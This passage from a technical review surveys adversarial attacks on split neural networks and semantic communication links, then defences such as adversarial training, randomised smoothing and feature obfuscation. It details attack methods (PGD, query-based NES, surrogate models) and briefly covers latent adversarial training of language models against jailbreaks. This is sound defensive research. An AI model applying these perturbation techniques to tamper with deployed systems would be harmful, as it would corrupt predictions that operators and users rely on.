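The crafted signal greatly reduced accuracy even at low PNR, while Gaussian jamming did not have much effect unless its power was far above that of the receiver's noise. Sagduyu and colleagues plot these results but do not state the accuracies. Adding a small perturbation (strength 0.1) to the image as well made the radio attack more effective.

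They do give figures for an attack on the image alone. At strength 0.3, it cut accuracy to 11% and raised the mean squared error of the rebuilt image from 0.019 to 0.09. They call the 0.09 error small and conclude that an attack can change the meaning while leaving the picture nearly intact. But if pixels run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image would have an error of only about 0.095 on MNIST. The rebuilt pictures must have been poor, so this result is weak evidence for a subtle attack.

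### Power, timing and knowledge of the channel

The simulation delivers the perturbation to the receiver exactly as the attacker computed it. A real transmitter faces several obstacles.

The attacker has limited transmit power, and the attack's effect depends on how much of that power reaches the server. A weak transmitter near the server can therefore have more effect than a strong one far away. For this reason, *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) defines the ratio of attack power to signal power both at the transmitters and at the receiver.

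The perturbation also has to be synchronized with the features. If it arrives one symbol late, each change affects the wrong feature and probably does little more than noise would. The attacker cannot wait to receive a symbol before altering it, so they have to predict the features or prepare a perturbation that works for many inputs.

Finally, the attacker needs to know how their own path rotates the signal. If the tail is linear and every symbol arrives rotated by an angle $\varphi$, the intended effect is multiplied by $\cos\varphi$. A rotation of 60° halves the effect, 90° removes it, and 180° makes the perturbation support the correct class. Some simulations leave out these difficulties. In *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026), for example, the attacker knows the whole model and the current state of the channel.

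Tests on real radios suggest that hardware does not prevent attacks that use crafted signals. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers that infer people's movements from changes in Wi-Fi signals. A trained network computed each perturbation in 0.6 ms, well within the 20 ms between measurements, and the live attack performed much like the offline version. However, these classifiers take channel measurements as input, rather than features sent by a device.

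*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) treats a similar system more cautiously. The receiver's automatic gain control and synchronisation have no useful gradients, so the paper perturbs the digital measurements instead and treats the resulting damage as an upper bound on what a radio attacker could do. This bound holds only if the digital attack finds the worst perturbation.

*DeepGuard* (2025) reports extensive experiments with learned transmissions on real radios, but they concern eavesdropping. The survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) calls for testbeds where researchers can inject hostile waveforms.

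It is also unclear whether analogue transmission is the weaker design. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that semantic systems can be more robust than conventional coded ones, measured by the least attack power that causes a given distortion. For split computing, the type of failure matters as well as the power needed, because jamming a digital link usually delays or blocks the answer to the device, while perturbing an analogue link can make the answer wrong.

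### A malicious relay

An attacker who forwards the signal avoids most of these obstacles. *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener, 2026) studies a relay halfway between source and destination. The source broadcasts the features of a CIFAR-10 image to the relay and the destination. The relay then sends its own version in a separate time slot or frequency band, and the destination classifies the image from both versions.

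The malicious relay passes what it receives through a small network with 51,000 parameters and adds the output to its transmission. The attacker trains this network in advance, using the parameters of the destination's classifier, to make the classifier's predictions uncertain and different from its normal predictions. Once trained, the network produces perturbations without the true label or a search. Sagduyu and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy with the perturbation's weight set to 0.2. The network also scales its output by a learned factor, so the perturbation was not necessarily a fifth as strong as the signal.

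The relay is a better model of an on-path attacker than a distant jammer is, because it receives the features before it transmits. Unlike the server in split computing, the destination also receives an untampered copy from the source. In this simulation, however, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the relay's signal arrives on average 16 times as strong as that copy.

### Crafted perturbations, noise and packet loss

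Random changes to many features mostly cancel out, as in the toy example, while changes chosen by an attacker add up. With a linear tail and $n$ features, random noise typically needs $n$ times the power of the best perturbation to shift the margin as far. That is 16 dB more for the 40 values in the MNIST system and 40 dB more for the 9,408 features in the BottleFit example. Real tails are not linear, but the calculation is a reason to expect a wider gap between noise and chosen perturbations in split computing than in small radio systems.

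Okada and Nishio measured the effects of noise and packet loss on a split ResNet-18. Gaussian noise in the features lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 89% to below 50% at a standard deviation of 1.1, and to about 35% at 1.5. They simulated packet loss by setting each feature to zero with a fixed probability. Accuracy fell as the loss rate rose and collapsed when the rate exceeded about 50%.

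Their correction network on the device greatly improved accuracy once they had trained it under the same conditions. Accuracy stayed above 84% at a noise level of 1.5, and above 90% with three quarters of the features missing. Deleting a random fraction $p$ of the features changes the tensor by about $\sqrt p$ of its length, so the system tolerated a random change of about 87% of the tensor's length when three quarters were missing.

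That is not evidence of robustness to attack. Okada and Nishio suggest that the correction helps by spreading information over more of the tensor, so that no small group of features is essential, but an attacker who shifts every feature slightly does not depend on such a group. Their simulation also simplifies packet loss, since a lost packet would usually remove a whole run of values at once.

### Cars that share features

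A car can detect more objects if nearby cars send it features computed from their own sensors. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, tested what happens when one sender is malicious. Each car turns its laser scan into a map of features seen from above. The receiving car aligns the maps with its own position, combines them in a graph neural network, and detects other vehicles.

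The white-box attacker used PGD and could change each feature by at most 0.1. The measure is average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve, where a detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by more than 0.7 (the shared area divided by the combined area). The number of cars includes both the receiver and the attacker:

| Average precision (%) | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
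|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 |
| One attacker | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| One attacker, simple averaging instead of the graph network | 0.90 | 12.93 | 41.77 |
| One attacker, median inside the graph network | 12.8 | 67.70 | 86.30 |

With the standard network, the attack lowered the detection score by 75 points when there were two cars and by 17 when there were six. Uniform noise with the same limit per feature did not affect detection, so the damage came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

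If the receiver averages $N$ maps, a perturbation $\delta$ in one of them changes the result by only $\delta/N$, so more honest senders weaken the attack. A median can limit the attack more effectively, because as long as attackers are a minority, each median value lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the forged ones are. But the median also discards useful information. With six cars and no attack, it lowered precision from 92.94% to 90.75%.

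The damage depends on the number of cars and whether the attackers coordinate, as well as on the proportion of attackers. With half the cars malicious and cooperating, precision was 7.55% with two cars, 28.31% with four, and 35.13% with six. Three attackers among six cars did less damage when they could not coordinate, leaving precision at 51.58%.

A receiver can also check whether the messages agree. For instance, it can run the detector on different subsets of the messages and distrust a sender whose message changes the detections far more than the others do. This requires several honest senders with overlapping views of the scene.

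A split-computing server receives features from only one device, so taking an average or median leaves the perturbation at full strength, and the server has no second view to compare it with. Even the experiment with two cars is more favourable to the defender, because the receiving car has its own unaltered features. Sending the same features twice does not help if both copies cross the link that the attacker controls.

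### Corrupted clients in vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, several clients hold different information about the same case. Each client runs its own small network and sends the resulting features (its embedding) to a server, which combines the clients' embeddings into one prediction. In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) assume an on-path attacker who can alter only a few clients' traffic and does not know the server's network or the other clients' embeddings.

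The budget depends on the range of the corrupted embeddings:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\beta\,(h_{\max}-h_{\min}).$$

If the feature values run from 0 to 10 and $\beta = 0.15$, each can change by up to 1.5. This limit scales with the features, but a single extreme value raises it for all the others.

The attacker sees the class probabilities that the server returns and uses them to estimate the gradient with NES, a score-based attack that Zhang and colleagues also tested. The attacker must also choose which clients to attack. Yao and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the attacker tries different groups of clients, keeps a running estimate of each group's success rate, and drops any group whose best result falls below the average of the leading group. In the test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, each picture is cut into strips for seven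 clients, which gives 21 possible pairs. At $\beta = 0.15$, the method settled on clients 1 and 7 after about 140 rounds.

Across six datasets, the attack's success rate was 38–99% at making the server return a chosen class and 41–99% at moving predictions away from their original class. The choice of clients significantly affected the results, and attacking a random group each time was less effective. On Fashion-MNIST, raising $\beta$ above 0.3 hardly improved the attack.

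The attacker could send up to 2,000 queries for each sample. Yao and colleagues justify repeated queries by the need to cope with lost transmissions, but a few retries would be enough. At 61.9 ms per request, as in the car-to-cloud system described earlier, 2,000 queries would take about two minutes.

More clients made the attack harder here too. With the same number of clients corrupted, the attack needed more queries against ten clients than against seven. Unlike the cars, these clients hold different information and cannot outvote a false embedding, but each one contributes less to the prediction when there are more of them. The attack needed fewer queries as more clients were corrupted. An attacker who corrupts every client controls the server's entire input, as in split computing.

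An attacker also has more reason to perturb the features in this setting than is often the case in split computing. The server sends its prediction to every client, so forging the reply to two clients does not change what the others receive.

### What carries over to a single device

Crafted perturbations are more effective than noise even when there is only one sender or the channel is not analogue. Tu and colleagues found this advantage when the attacker altered the features digitally, much as an on-path attacker would in split computing.

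Tu and colleagues' tests of surrogate models are also relevant, because the attacker perturbs features and does not need the inputs behind the intercepted messages. Attacks using a surrogate trained in the ordinary way lowered precision with two cars only from 82.19% to 81.31%. Two networks can perform the same task with different features, such as the same channels in another order. They therefore added a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish intercepted features from the surrogate's, and trained the surrogate to fool it. Attacks using this surrogate lowered precision to 72.45%. In a second task, detecting objects on a table from several cameras, the same method lowered precision from 66.28% to 42.59%.

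Reading the traffic helps an attacker craft feature perturbations, but much less than knowing the tail's parameters does. The surrogates had the same architecture and training data as the target, which favours the attacker. The mix also included honest features, which favour the defender but would be absent in a system with a single device.

Video gives the attacker more time to optimize a perturbation. In the car experiments, the attacker took one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation, shifted to match the car's movement. With two cars, this lowered precision to 7.55%, compared with 56.98% when the attacker started afresh each frame. An attacker who knows the tail has the same opportunity against a split system that processes a camera stream.

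When a tensor spans many packets and the attacker can alter only some of them, choosing which packets to alter may resemble the problem of choosing clients. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies a similar choice of which messages to perturb among cooperating agents trained by reinforcement learning. The query attack would suit a malicious device owner, who can send many requests, better than an attacker on the network path.

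The limits on radio attackers give little protection to an ordinary split system. An on-path attacker who can rewrite unauthenticated packets does not need transmit power, symbol timing or knowledge of the channel, and can recompute the checksum after altering the data.

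## Training the network to withstand perturbed features

An operator who cannot rule out tampering on the link can train the tail to give the right answer even when the features are perturbed. Adversarial training, the usual way to protect image classifiers against perturbed pictures, works the same way at the split point, except that the training program perturbs the features instead of the pixels.

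### The objective and one training step

For a budget $\varepsilon$, the operator looks for tail parameters $\theta_f$, and head parameters $\theta_g$ if the head is trainable too, that solve

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(g(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked features.

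In one training step, the program runs a batch of labelled inputs through the head to get their features $h$. It then holds the parameters fixed and uses PGD to search for the $\delta$ that most increases the loss for each input. It computes the loss at $h+\delta$ and updates the tail's parameters to lower it. If the head is trainable, the program treats $\delta$ as a constant and also passes the gradient back through $h$ to the head. With $K$ steps of PGD, each batch takes about $K+1$ forward and backward passes through the tail instead of one. The head's forward pass runs only once, so training takes less computation when the split is later.

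In the toy example, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, the worst $l_\infty$ perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.12$ changes the features to $(0.28, 0.62, 0.08)$ and lowers the margin from 0.4 to $-0.02$. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, rises from 0.513 to 0.703. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.505 times the perturbed features to the weights, which become about $(2.14, -0.69, 0.54)$. The attacker now needs $\varepsilon$ above 0.184 to flip the class, compared with 0.114 before the step. Real training has to find weights that work for many examples, so robustness improves more slowly and accuracy on unperturbed inputs usually falls somewhat.

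Even a perfect solution protects only against perturbations within the budget, so it does not help against an attacker who replaces the whole tensor with recorded features of another class.

### Keeping the scale of the features fixed

A trainable head can lower the training loss without making the system harder to attack. If the head enlarges the features and the tail shrinks its weights to match, a fixed $\varepsilon$ becomes smaller relative to the features. In the toy example, a tenfold enlargement lowers the loss under attack from 0.703 to 0.530, close to the 0.513 without an attack. Gradient descent tends to enlarge the features because each small enlargement lowers the loss. An attacker on a digital link can enlarge the perturbation by the same factor, which cancels the improvement.

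Freezing the head prevents this. Another solution is to normalise the features before perturbing them, for example to

$$\tilde h=\sqrt n\,\frac{h}{\|h\|_2},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. Their root-mean-square size is then always 1. A third is to use a relative budget, such as $\|\delta\|_2\le\rho\|h\|_2$, which grows with the features. Radio systems have a natural version of this limit in the transmitter's power, and *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* describes training against perturbations with limits on power and bandwidth.

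The normalisation should use the same norm as the budget. Suppose the program fixes the $l_2$ length of 9,408 features at about 97 but limits the attack under $l_\infty$. The head could put nearly all of that length into one feature, and a change of 0.3 in that feature would hardly matter. Limiting every feature to a fixed range, as quantisation does, suits an $l_\infty$ budget better.

### From regularisation to latent adversarial training

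In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017), Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues perturbed hidden layers mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. To avoid a separate search for perturbations, they stored the sign of the gradient at each layer for one batch, scaled it, and added it to the features of the next batch. Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 94.1% for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet on ImageNet.

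The layerwise method improved robustness less than training on perturbed images did. Under FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an ordinary network scored 34.7%, one trained with the layerwise method 68.4%, and one trained on FGSM-perturbed images 77.1%. FGSM was the only attack used in this comparison, and networks that withstand FGSM can fail completely against PGD.

To improve robustness, Kumari and colleagues started with networks already trained on PGD-perturbed images, whose hidden layers remained easy to attack. They trained these networks for a few more epochs on both perturbed images and perturbed features at one hidden layer, a method they called latent adversarial training. The limit on the feature perturbation scaled with the features, so enlarging the features would not have made the networks more robust.

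For comparison, they gave the same networks extra training on perturbed images alone, or with Gaussian noise in place of the crafted feature perturbations. The table gives accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the images, with accuracy on unperturbed images in brackets:

| Dataset | Images only | Gaussian feature noise | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% (87.27%) | 46.41% (87.31%) | 53.04% (87.80%) |
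| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% (60.38%) | 21.86% (60.27%) | 26.41% (60.94%) |
| SVHN | 53.52% (91.88%) | 53.96% (92.45%) | 59.97% (91.65%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% (91.83%) | 17.32% (91.59%) | 20.11% (89.86%) |
| MNIST | 92.92% (98.40%) | 92.16% (98.28%) | 93.31% (98.38%) |

The extra training reduced clean accuracy only slightly, except on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. But the original adversarial training had already caused most of the loss. On CIFAR-10, it had lowered clean accuracy from 95.01% to 87.25%.

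Kumari and colleagues report results for the best-performing layer on each dataset, which makes the gains look slightly larger than an operator should expect. On CIFAR-10, however, choosing one of four layers at random at each step worked almost as well. Accuracy under attacks on the hidden layers themselves also improved at most of the layers they tested. This result is more relevant to split computing, but they only plot it and give no numbers.

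Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used hidden-layer perturbations to make training cheaper. One backward pass through a network produces the gradient at every layer, so a program can compute an FGSM-style step for several layers at once:

$$\delta_k=\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k}L\big).$$

To a first approximation, this perturbation raises the loss by $\eta_k\|\nabla_{h_k}L\|_1$. Training on it therefore pushes down the gradient's $l_1$ norm, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes at that layer. Their results on CIFAR-10, for attacks on the images with a budget of 8/255, were as follows:

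| Where training adds perturbations | Clean | PGD attack | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, seven PGD steps | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383 min |
| Images, one FGSM step | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 101 min |
| Images and two early layers, one step | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 105 min |
| Images and two late layers, one step | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | not given |

Against AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, adding perturbations at the early layers during training kept most of the robustness of seven-step training in about a quarter of the time, while adding them only at the late layers failed completely. These attacks were on the images, so a network that fails this test might still withstand perturbations of its late features. The result is therefore no reason to avoid training at a late split point.

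Researchers have since applied latent adversarial training to language models, usually to keep them from producing harmful answers. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024 to protect against failures for which developers have no example inputs. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps with an $l_2$ budget of 6.0 at the embeddings and three later layers. The perturbations make a harmful answer more likely, and training then raises the probability of a harmless one. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) finds that interventions work best when they avoid very late layers. These models run on one system, and the perturbations stand in for unforeseen inputs, so the results do not measure protection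 against someone who alters features between device and server.

### Tests on systems that send their features

Tu and colleagues trained the feature-sharing car network against its own white-box attack. The average precision with four cars, including the receiver, was as follows:

| Training | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.93% | 52.31% | 28.31% | 12.07% |
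| Against one attacker | 90.09% | 90.00% | 81.95% | 75.28% |
| Against two attackers | 89.71% | 89.68% | 88.91% | 88.33% |
| Against three attackers | 89.55% | 89.51% | 88.94% | 88.51% |

Training against three attackers recovered nearly all the lost precision but lowered precision by 0.38 points when there was no attack. Training against one attacker gave incomplete protection against two or three.

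This is the most encouraging result for features sent over a link, but it probably overstates what a split system would gain. The car attack took only one gradient step per frame, and Park and Lee's FGSM results show that resistance to a one-step attack can disappear under a stronger one. Training also adjusts all the network's parameters while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so some of the improvement could come from enlarging the features, whose final size Tu and colleagues do not report. The receiving car also has its own unaltered features.

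The more recent *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) compares several places to train. In its system, a transmitter encodes a sentence and sends it over a simulated noisy channel to a receiver, which reconstructs it. The transmitter turns each word into 128 numbers (the embedding), processes them in three Transformer layers (the encoder), and compresses the result to 16 numbers, which correspond to the features sent in split computing. The attacker uses compromised software on the transmitter to add a perturbation of up to 0.3 per value to the output of one of these three steps.

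BLEU here measures how many words of the reconstruction match the original, with 1 as a perfect score. On transcripts of the European Parliament, attacking the encoder's output lowered the undefended system's score to about 0.10. Adversarial training at the encoder's output raised the score under attack to 0.64, but lowered the score without an attack by 0.26. Training at the embedding worked better against the same attack, raising the score by 0.615, and lowered the score without an attack by only 0.086. However, training at the encoder's output made the system much more vulnerable to attacks at the embedding.

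This result seems to contradict Kumari and colleagues, who found that training on perturbed inputs left the hidden layers vulnerable, but the difference may come from the perturbation budgets. A change of 0.3 per value at the embedding can change the encoder's output by much more than 0.3, so training at the embedding may prepare the later layers for larger changes than the encoder attack allows. Kumari and colleagues set the hidden-layer budget to match how much input attacks changed those layers' values, so training on perturbed inputs had no such advantage.

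The large gains were at a layer inside the transmitter, which an on-path attacker cannot reach. Attacking the compressed features lowered the score by only about 0.04, and adversarial training there gained at most 0.021. Slim and colleagues attribute the small drop to the bottleneck, where the gradient was smallest. Training with channel noise at the same point may also have taught the network to tolerate small perturbations. The features had a typical size of 1, so a perturbation of 0.3 was at most 30% of their length, while the noise at the test's signal-to-noise ratio of 9 dB was about 35%. The attack may also have been weak. Its step size was 1, more than three times the budget, so every value jumped to $+0.3$ or $-0.3$ at each step and PGD could not refine the perturbation gradually.

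Slim and colleagues also replaced the text decoder with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. This version closely resembles split inference, with the encoder at one end of a channel and the classifier at the other. Training with perturbations of the embedding, the encoder's output, or both produced classifiers that gave the same answer for every review, with clean accuracies of 49–50%. Training with perturbations of the transmitted features avoided this and kept clean accuracy at 84–89%. But perturbing those features had little effect even on the undefended classifier, and the trained version did worse than the undefended one when the embedding was attacked.

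The constant answers have a plausible explanation. Suppose the classifier gives the right class a probability $q$ without an attack, and the attack can reverse this to $1-q$. Slim and colleagues weighted clean and attacked examples equally, so the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big(\ln q+\ln(1-q)\big),$$

which is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$. If the attack can flip most answers early in training, before the classes are well separated, the best immediate response is to guess. Slim and colleagues suggest that a smaller budget (0.1 or less) or at least four classes might avoid the problem, but they did not test this.

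Their classifier handles text over a simulated channel. There seems to be no published test of adversarial training on an image classifier split between one device and one server, the standard case in split computing. Recent work on such systems has mostly used other approaches. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, for example, tries to detect altered features under noise. The survey *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026) describes joint training for adversarial perturbations and channel noise, and *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications* (2023) trains against several kinds of over-the-air perturbation, but both concern semantic communication.

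### Training for noise and lost packets

Operators already train split networks for unreliable links. The objective then contains an average over random disturbances $\nu$ instead of a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_\nu\big[L(f(g(x)+\nu),y)\big].$$

For lost packets, the program deletes random features instead of adding noise. Okada and Nishio tested an actual split image classifier, though in simulation, and their correction network on the device greatly improved accuracy under both noise and packet loss. They report no test with crafted perturbations.

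Part of their improvement under noise may come from larger feature values. The correction network adds its output to the features before the noise affects them, and nothing in the published design limits the size of the sum, so the same noise could be smaller relative to the features. Larger values cannot explain the improvement under packet loss, which deletes features whatever their size.

This training procedure also creates a risk. The server keeps its parameters secret, but it returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the features it received, so that the device can train its correction network. FGSM and PGD use the same gradient, so a malicious client could submit perturbed features repeatedly and run a white-box attack without seeing the tail. The operator should therefore limit who can use the training interface, and for how long.

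A network that tolerates noise does not necessarily tolerate attacks. For a linear tail with 9,408 features, noise has to be about 97 times as large per feature as the best perturbation to move the margin as far (a 40 dB gap). Training with noise of that size could be useful, but noise as small as the attack would do very little to make the tail more robust to it.

Kumari and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training with random noise and training with crafted perturbations. Adding Gaussian noise to the features during training changed accuracy under attack by about one point or less on all five datasets, while crafted perturbations at the same layers raised it by 4 to 7 points on all but MNIST. The paper does not state the noise level, so stronger noise might have helped more, and the attack was again on the images. Slim and colleagues also trained their text system with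 channel noise, and it still failed when the attacker perturbed the encoder's output, but the noise entered at a later point than the attack.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains language models on random perturbations of hidden layers and reports better robustness to the same kind of perturbation. This does not test whether the robustness transfers to crafted perturbations.

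None of these experiments tests whether, conversely, adversarial training protects against noise or packet loss, and there is little reason to expect that it helps much. With 9,408 features, an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.003 limits a perturbation's $l_2$ length to 0.29, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a length of about 24. An operator who wants protection against both attacks and transmission errors should train and test for both.

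### Randomised smoothing of the tail

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since a stronger attack may succeed where the one used in training failed. Park and Lee list randomised smoothing, which does provide a guarantee, among the provable defences, citing a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The method usually adds noise to the input of a whole network, but the same mathematics applies to a tail that takes the features as input.

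The server makes many copies of the received tensor, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to each, and runs the tail on all of them. It returns the class that wins most often. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning class, and $p_B$ an upper bound for every other class. Then no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

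under $l_2$ can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning class from the runner-up. Moving the features a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers the winner's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/s)$ and raises the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/s)$. The two probabilities are equal at $r=R$. With any other shape of boundary, an attacker who moves the features the same distance changes the probabilities less, so the guarantee holds for any tail.

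With $s = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. For the BottleFit features, with $12\times28\times28 = 9{,}408$ values, an $l_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ allows an $l_2$ length of up to $97\varepsilon$:

| $l_\infty$ budget | Greatest $l_2$ length | Within the radius of 0.32? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | No |

The guarantee covers Zhang and colleagues' smallest $l_\infty$ budget but not the next one they used on bottlenecks. The same radius covers a smaller $l_\infty$ budget as the tensor grows, only about 0.0007 for the 200,704 features after the third block of VGG16. This shrinkage is a stronger argument for small bottlenecks than the sample-size theorem, as long as the narrower network classifies noisy features as well as a wider one.

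The radius and its practical value also depend on the scale of the features. If their typical size is 1, the tensor has a length of about 97, and a radius of 0.32 is about 0.33% of that. An attacker who changed the scale factor in the payload by 1% would move the features outside the guarantee.

To cover a budget of 0.01, the operator can raise the noise to about $s = 0.76$ and keep $p_A$ at 0.9. The tail then has to classify features with three times as much noise. Training it on noisy features helps, but enough noise hides the differences between classes and lowers accuracy. The operator would have to measure the noise level at which this happens for each network. Average accuracy under noise is not enough, because 90% could mean that every image is classified correctly on 90% of the noise draws or that one image in ten always fails. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays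 the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius.

The alternative is to keep $s = 0.25$ and require more agreement between the copies, but this takes many passes because the server has to estimate $p_A$. To establish $p_A \ge 0.9$ with 99.9% confidence, about 930 of 1,000 copies must agree. If all 1,000 agree, the radius rises to about 0.62, which covers an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.006. Covering 0.01 would take unanimous agreement among more than 130,000 copies. Even using 1,000 copies multiplies the tail's computation by 1,000, in a system meant to save time and energy. With 100 copies, the server can still cover a budget of 0.003, but only for images on which nearly all of them agree.

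Smoothing takes less computation when applied to the features than when applied to the input. The device runs the head once and sends one tensor, and only the tail has to run again for each noisy copy, so a later split leaves less computation to repeat.

The server has to add the noise after the features arrive, because the certificate assumes that the attacker chooses $\delta$ without knowing the noise in each copy. If the device adds the noise before sending, for instance to protect privacy, an on-path attacker can see the noisy tensor and choose a perturbation to suit it, so the certificate no longer holds.

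## Hiding or randomising the features

Operators of split systems usually disguise the features to protect privacy. The device adds noise, removes detail or scrambles the order of the values, so that an eavesdropper or a curious server learns less about the input. This might also make it harder for an attacker to change the prediction. Intercepted features could be less useful for training a surrogate model, and a secret transform could hide which direction to perturb them in. But most experiments measure only how much an observer can learn.

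### How the methods work

*Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2019) trains noise to hide the input without changing the network's parameters. Training starts from a random tensor of the same shape as the features. The program adds this tensor to the features of training images, runs the tail, and adjusts the noise using a loss that balances accuracy against privacy. Once accuracy is acceptable, it fits a Laplace distribution to the tensor's values, stores the distribution and the rank order of the values, and discards the tensor. The experiments used 20 such distributions. For each request, the device picks one at random, draws new values from it, arranges them in the stored order and adds them to the features.

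Across six networks, Shredder reduced the mutual information between the input and the transmitted data by 74.70% and accuracy by 1.58%. It chooses the split point based on how much computation and communication it requires. For the same loss of accuracy, deeper splits gave more privacy.

Other methods retrain the head so that its features contain less information about the input. NoPeek adds a training penalty for statistical dependence between the features and the input. The Siamese defence trains the head with a pair of identical networks to produce features that are hard to invert.

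A device can also discard part of the tensor. DISCO uses a trained filter to select revealing channels and removes them. With principal component analysis (PCA), the device keeps only the part of each tensor that lies along the directions in which features vary most. In a vision transformer, which represents an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, the device can drop some tokens or merge similar ones.

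Shuffling keeps all the values but changes their order. The device may reorder channels or single values under a secret key, and the server then needs the key to restore the order. If the device shuffles tokens instead, the server needs no key, because transformer layers process tokens the same way in any order once each token contains information about its position.

### How well the features stay hidden

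The black-box attack by Ren and colleagues, which rebuilt recognisable images from ResNet-50 features, also works against some of these defences. It first maps the features into the code of a pretrained image autoencoder, then corrects that code in one step with an adapted image generator. The attacker needs pairs of images and features but no model parameters. Ren and colleagues claim that fewer than 4,096 pairs are enough, although their main experiments used exactly 4,096. When the attacker had only 128 pairs, a classifier recognised 27.7% of the images rebuilt from the last block, compared with 36.8% when the attacker had all 4,096.

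Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, used a stronger attacker who knows the head's parameters. They searched for an image whose features match the intercepted ones, using a face generator to keep the result realistic. Their measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Both papers tested defences at an early split:

| Study and split | Defence | Measure | Undefended | Defended |
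|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, ResNet-50, first stage | NoPeek and Laplace noise | Images recognised | 71.3% | 62.2% |
| Ren and colleagues, ResNet-50, first stage | DISCO | Images recognised | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues, ResNet-18, first of three splits | NoPeek | SSIM | 0.945 | 0.785 |
| Qiu and colleagues, ResNet-18, first of three splits | DISCO | SSIM | 0.945 | 0.922 |
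| Qiu and colleagues, ResNet-18, first of three splits | Siamese | SSIM | 0.945 | 0.929 |

Neither comparison lists how much the defences reduced accuracy. Splitting the network later hid more than DISCO or the Siamese defence did, since SSIM without any defence fell to 0.857 at the second split point and 0.697 at the third.

In *Position Matters*, shuffling the tokens of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, did not reduce the model's accuracy, but it gave little protection against an attacker who put the tokens back in order. Shuffling reduced the average SSIM of a conventional reconstruction from 0.700 to 0.246 over eleven split points. But each token still contained information about its original position. A small transformer trained to predict these positions remained accurate even at deep splits, and reordering the tokens restored most of the reconstruction quality.

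Dropping or merging tokens hid more. At a split after four of the twelve blocks, keeping 37 of the 197 tokens, including the classification token, gave the best balance between accuracy and privacy, with accuracy close to that of the full model. However, losing tokens seriously damaged the reconstructions only at the later splits of ViT-B/16. For a version pretrained to fill in missing patches, the SSIM of the reconstructions stayed above 0.5 at every depth tested.

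The paper's own defence removes the position signal from the head and retrains the head to keep the server's predictions unchanged. Combined with shuffling, it held SSIM for ViT-B/16 to 0.355–0.385 at splits after two to eight blocks, with accuracies of 78.3–81.4%. Training the head to mislead a position predictor lowered SSIM further, to 0.211–0.290, but reduced accuracy by another 6 to 13 percentage points.

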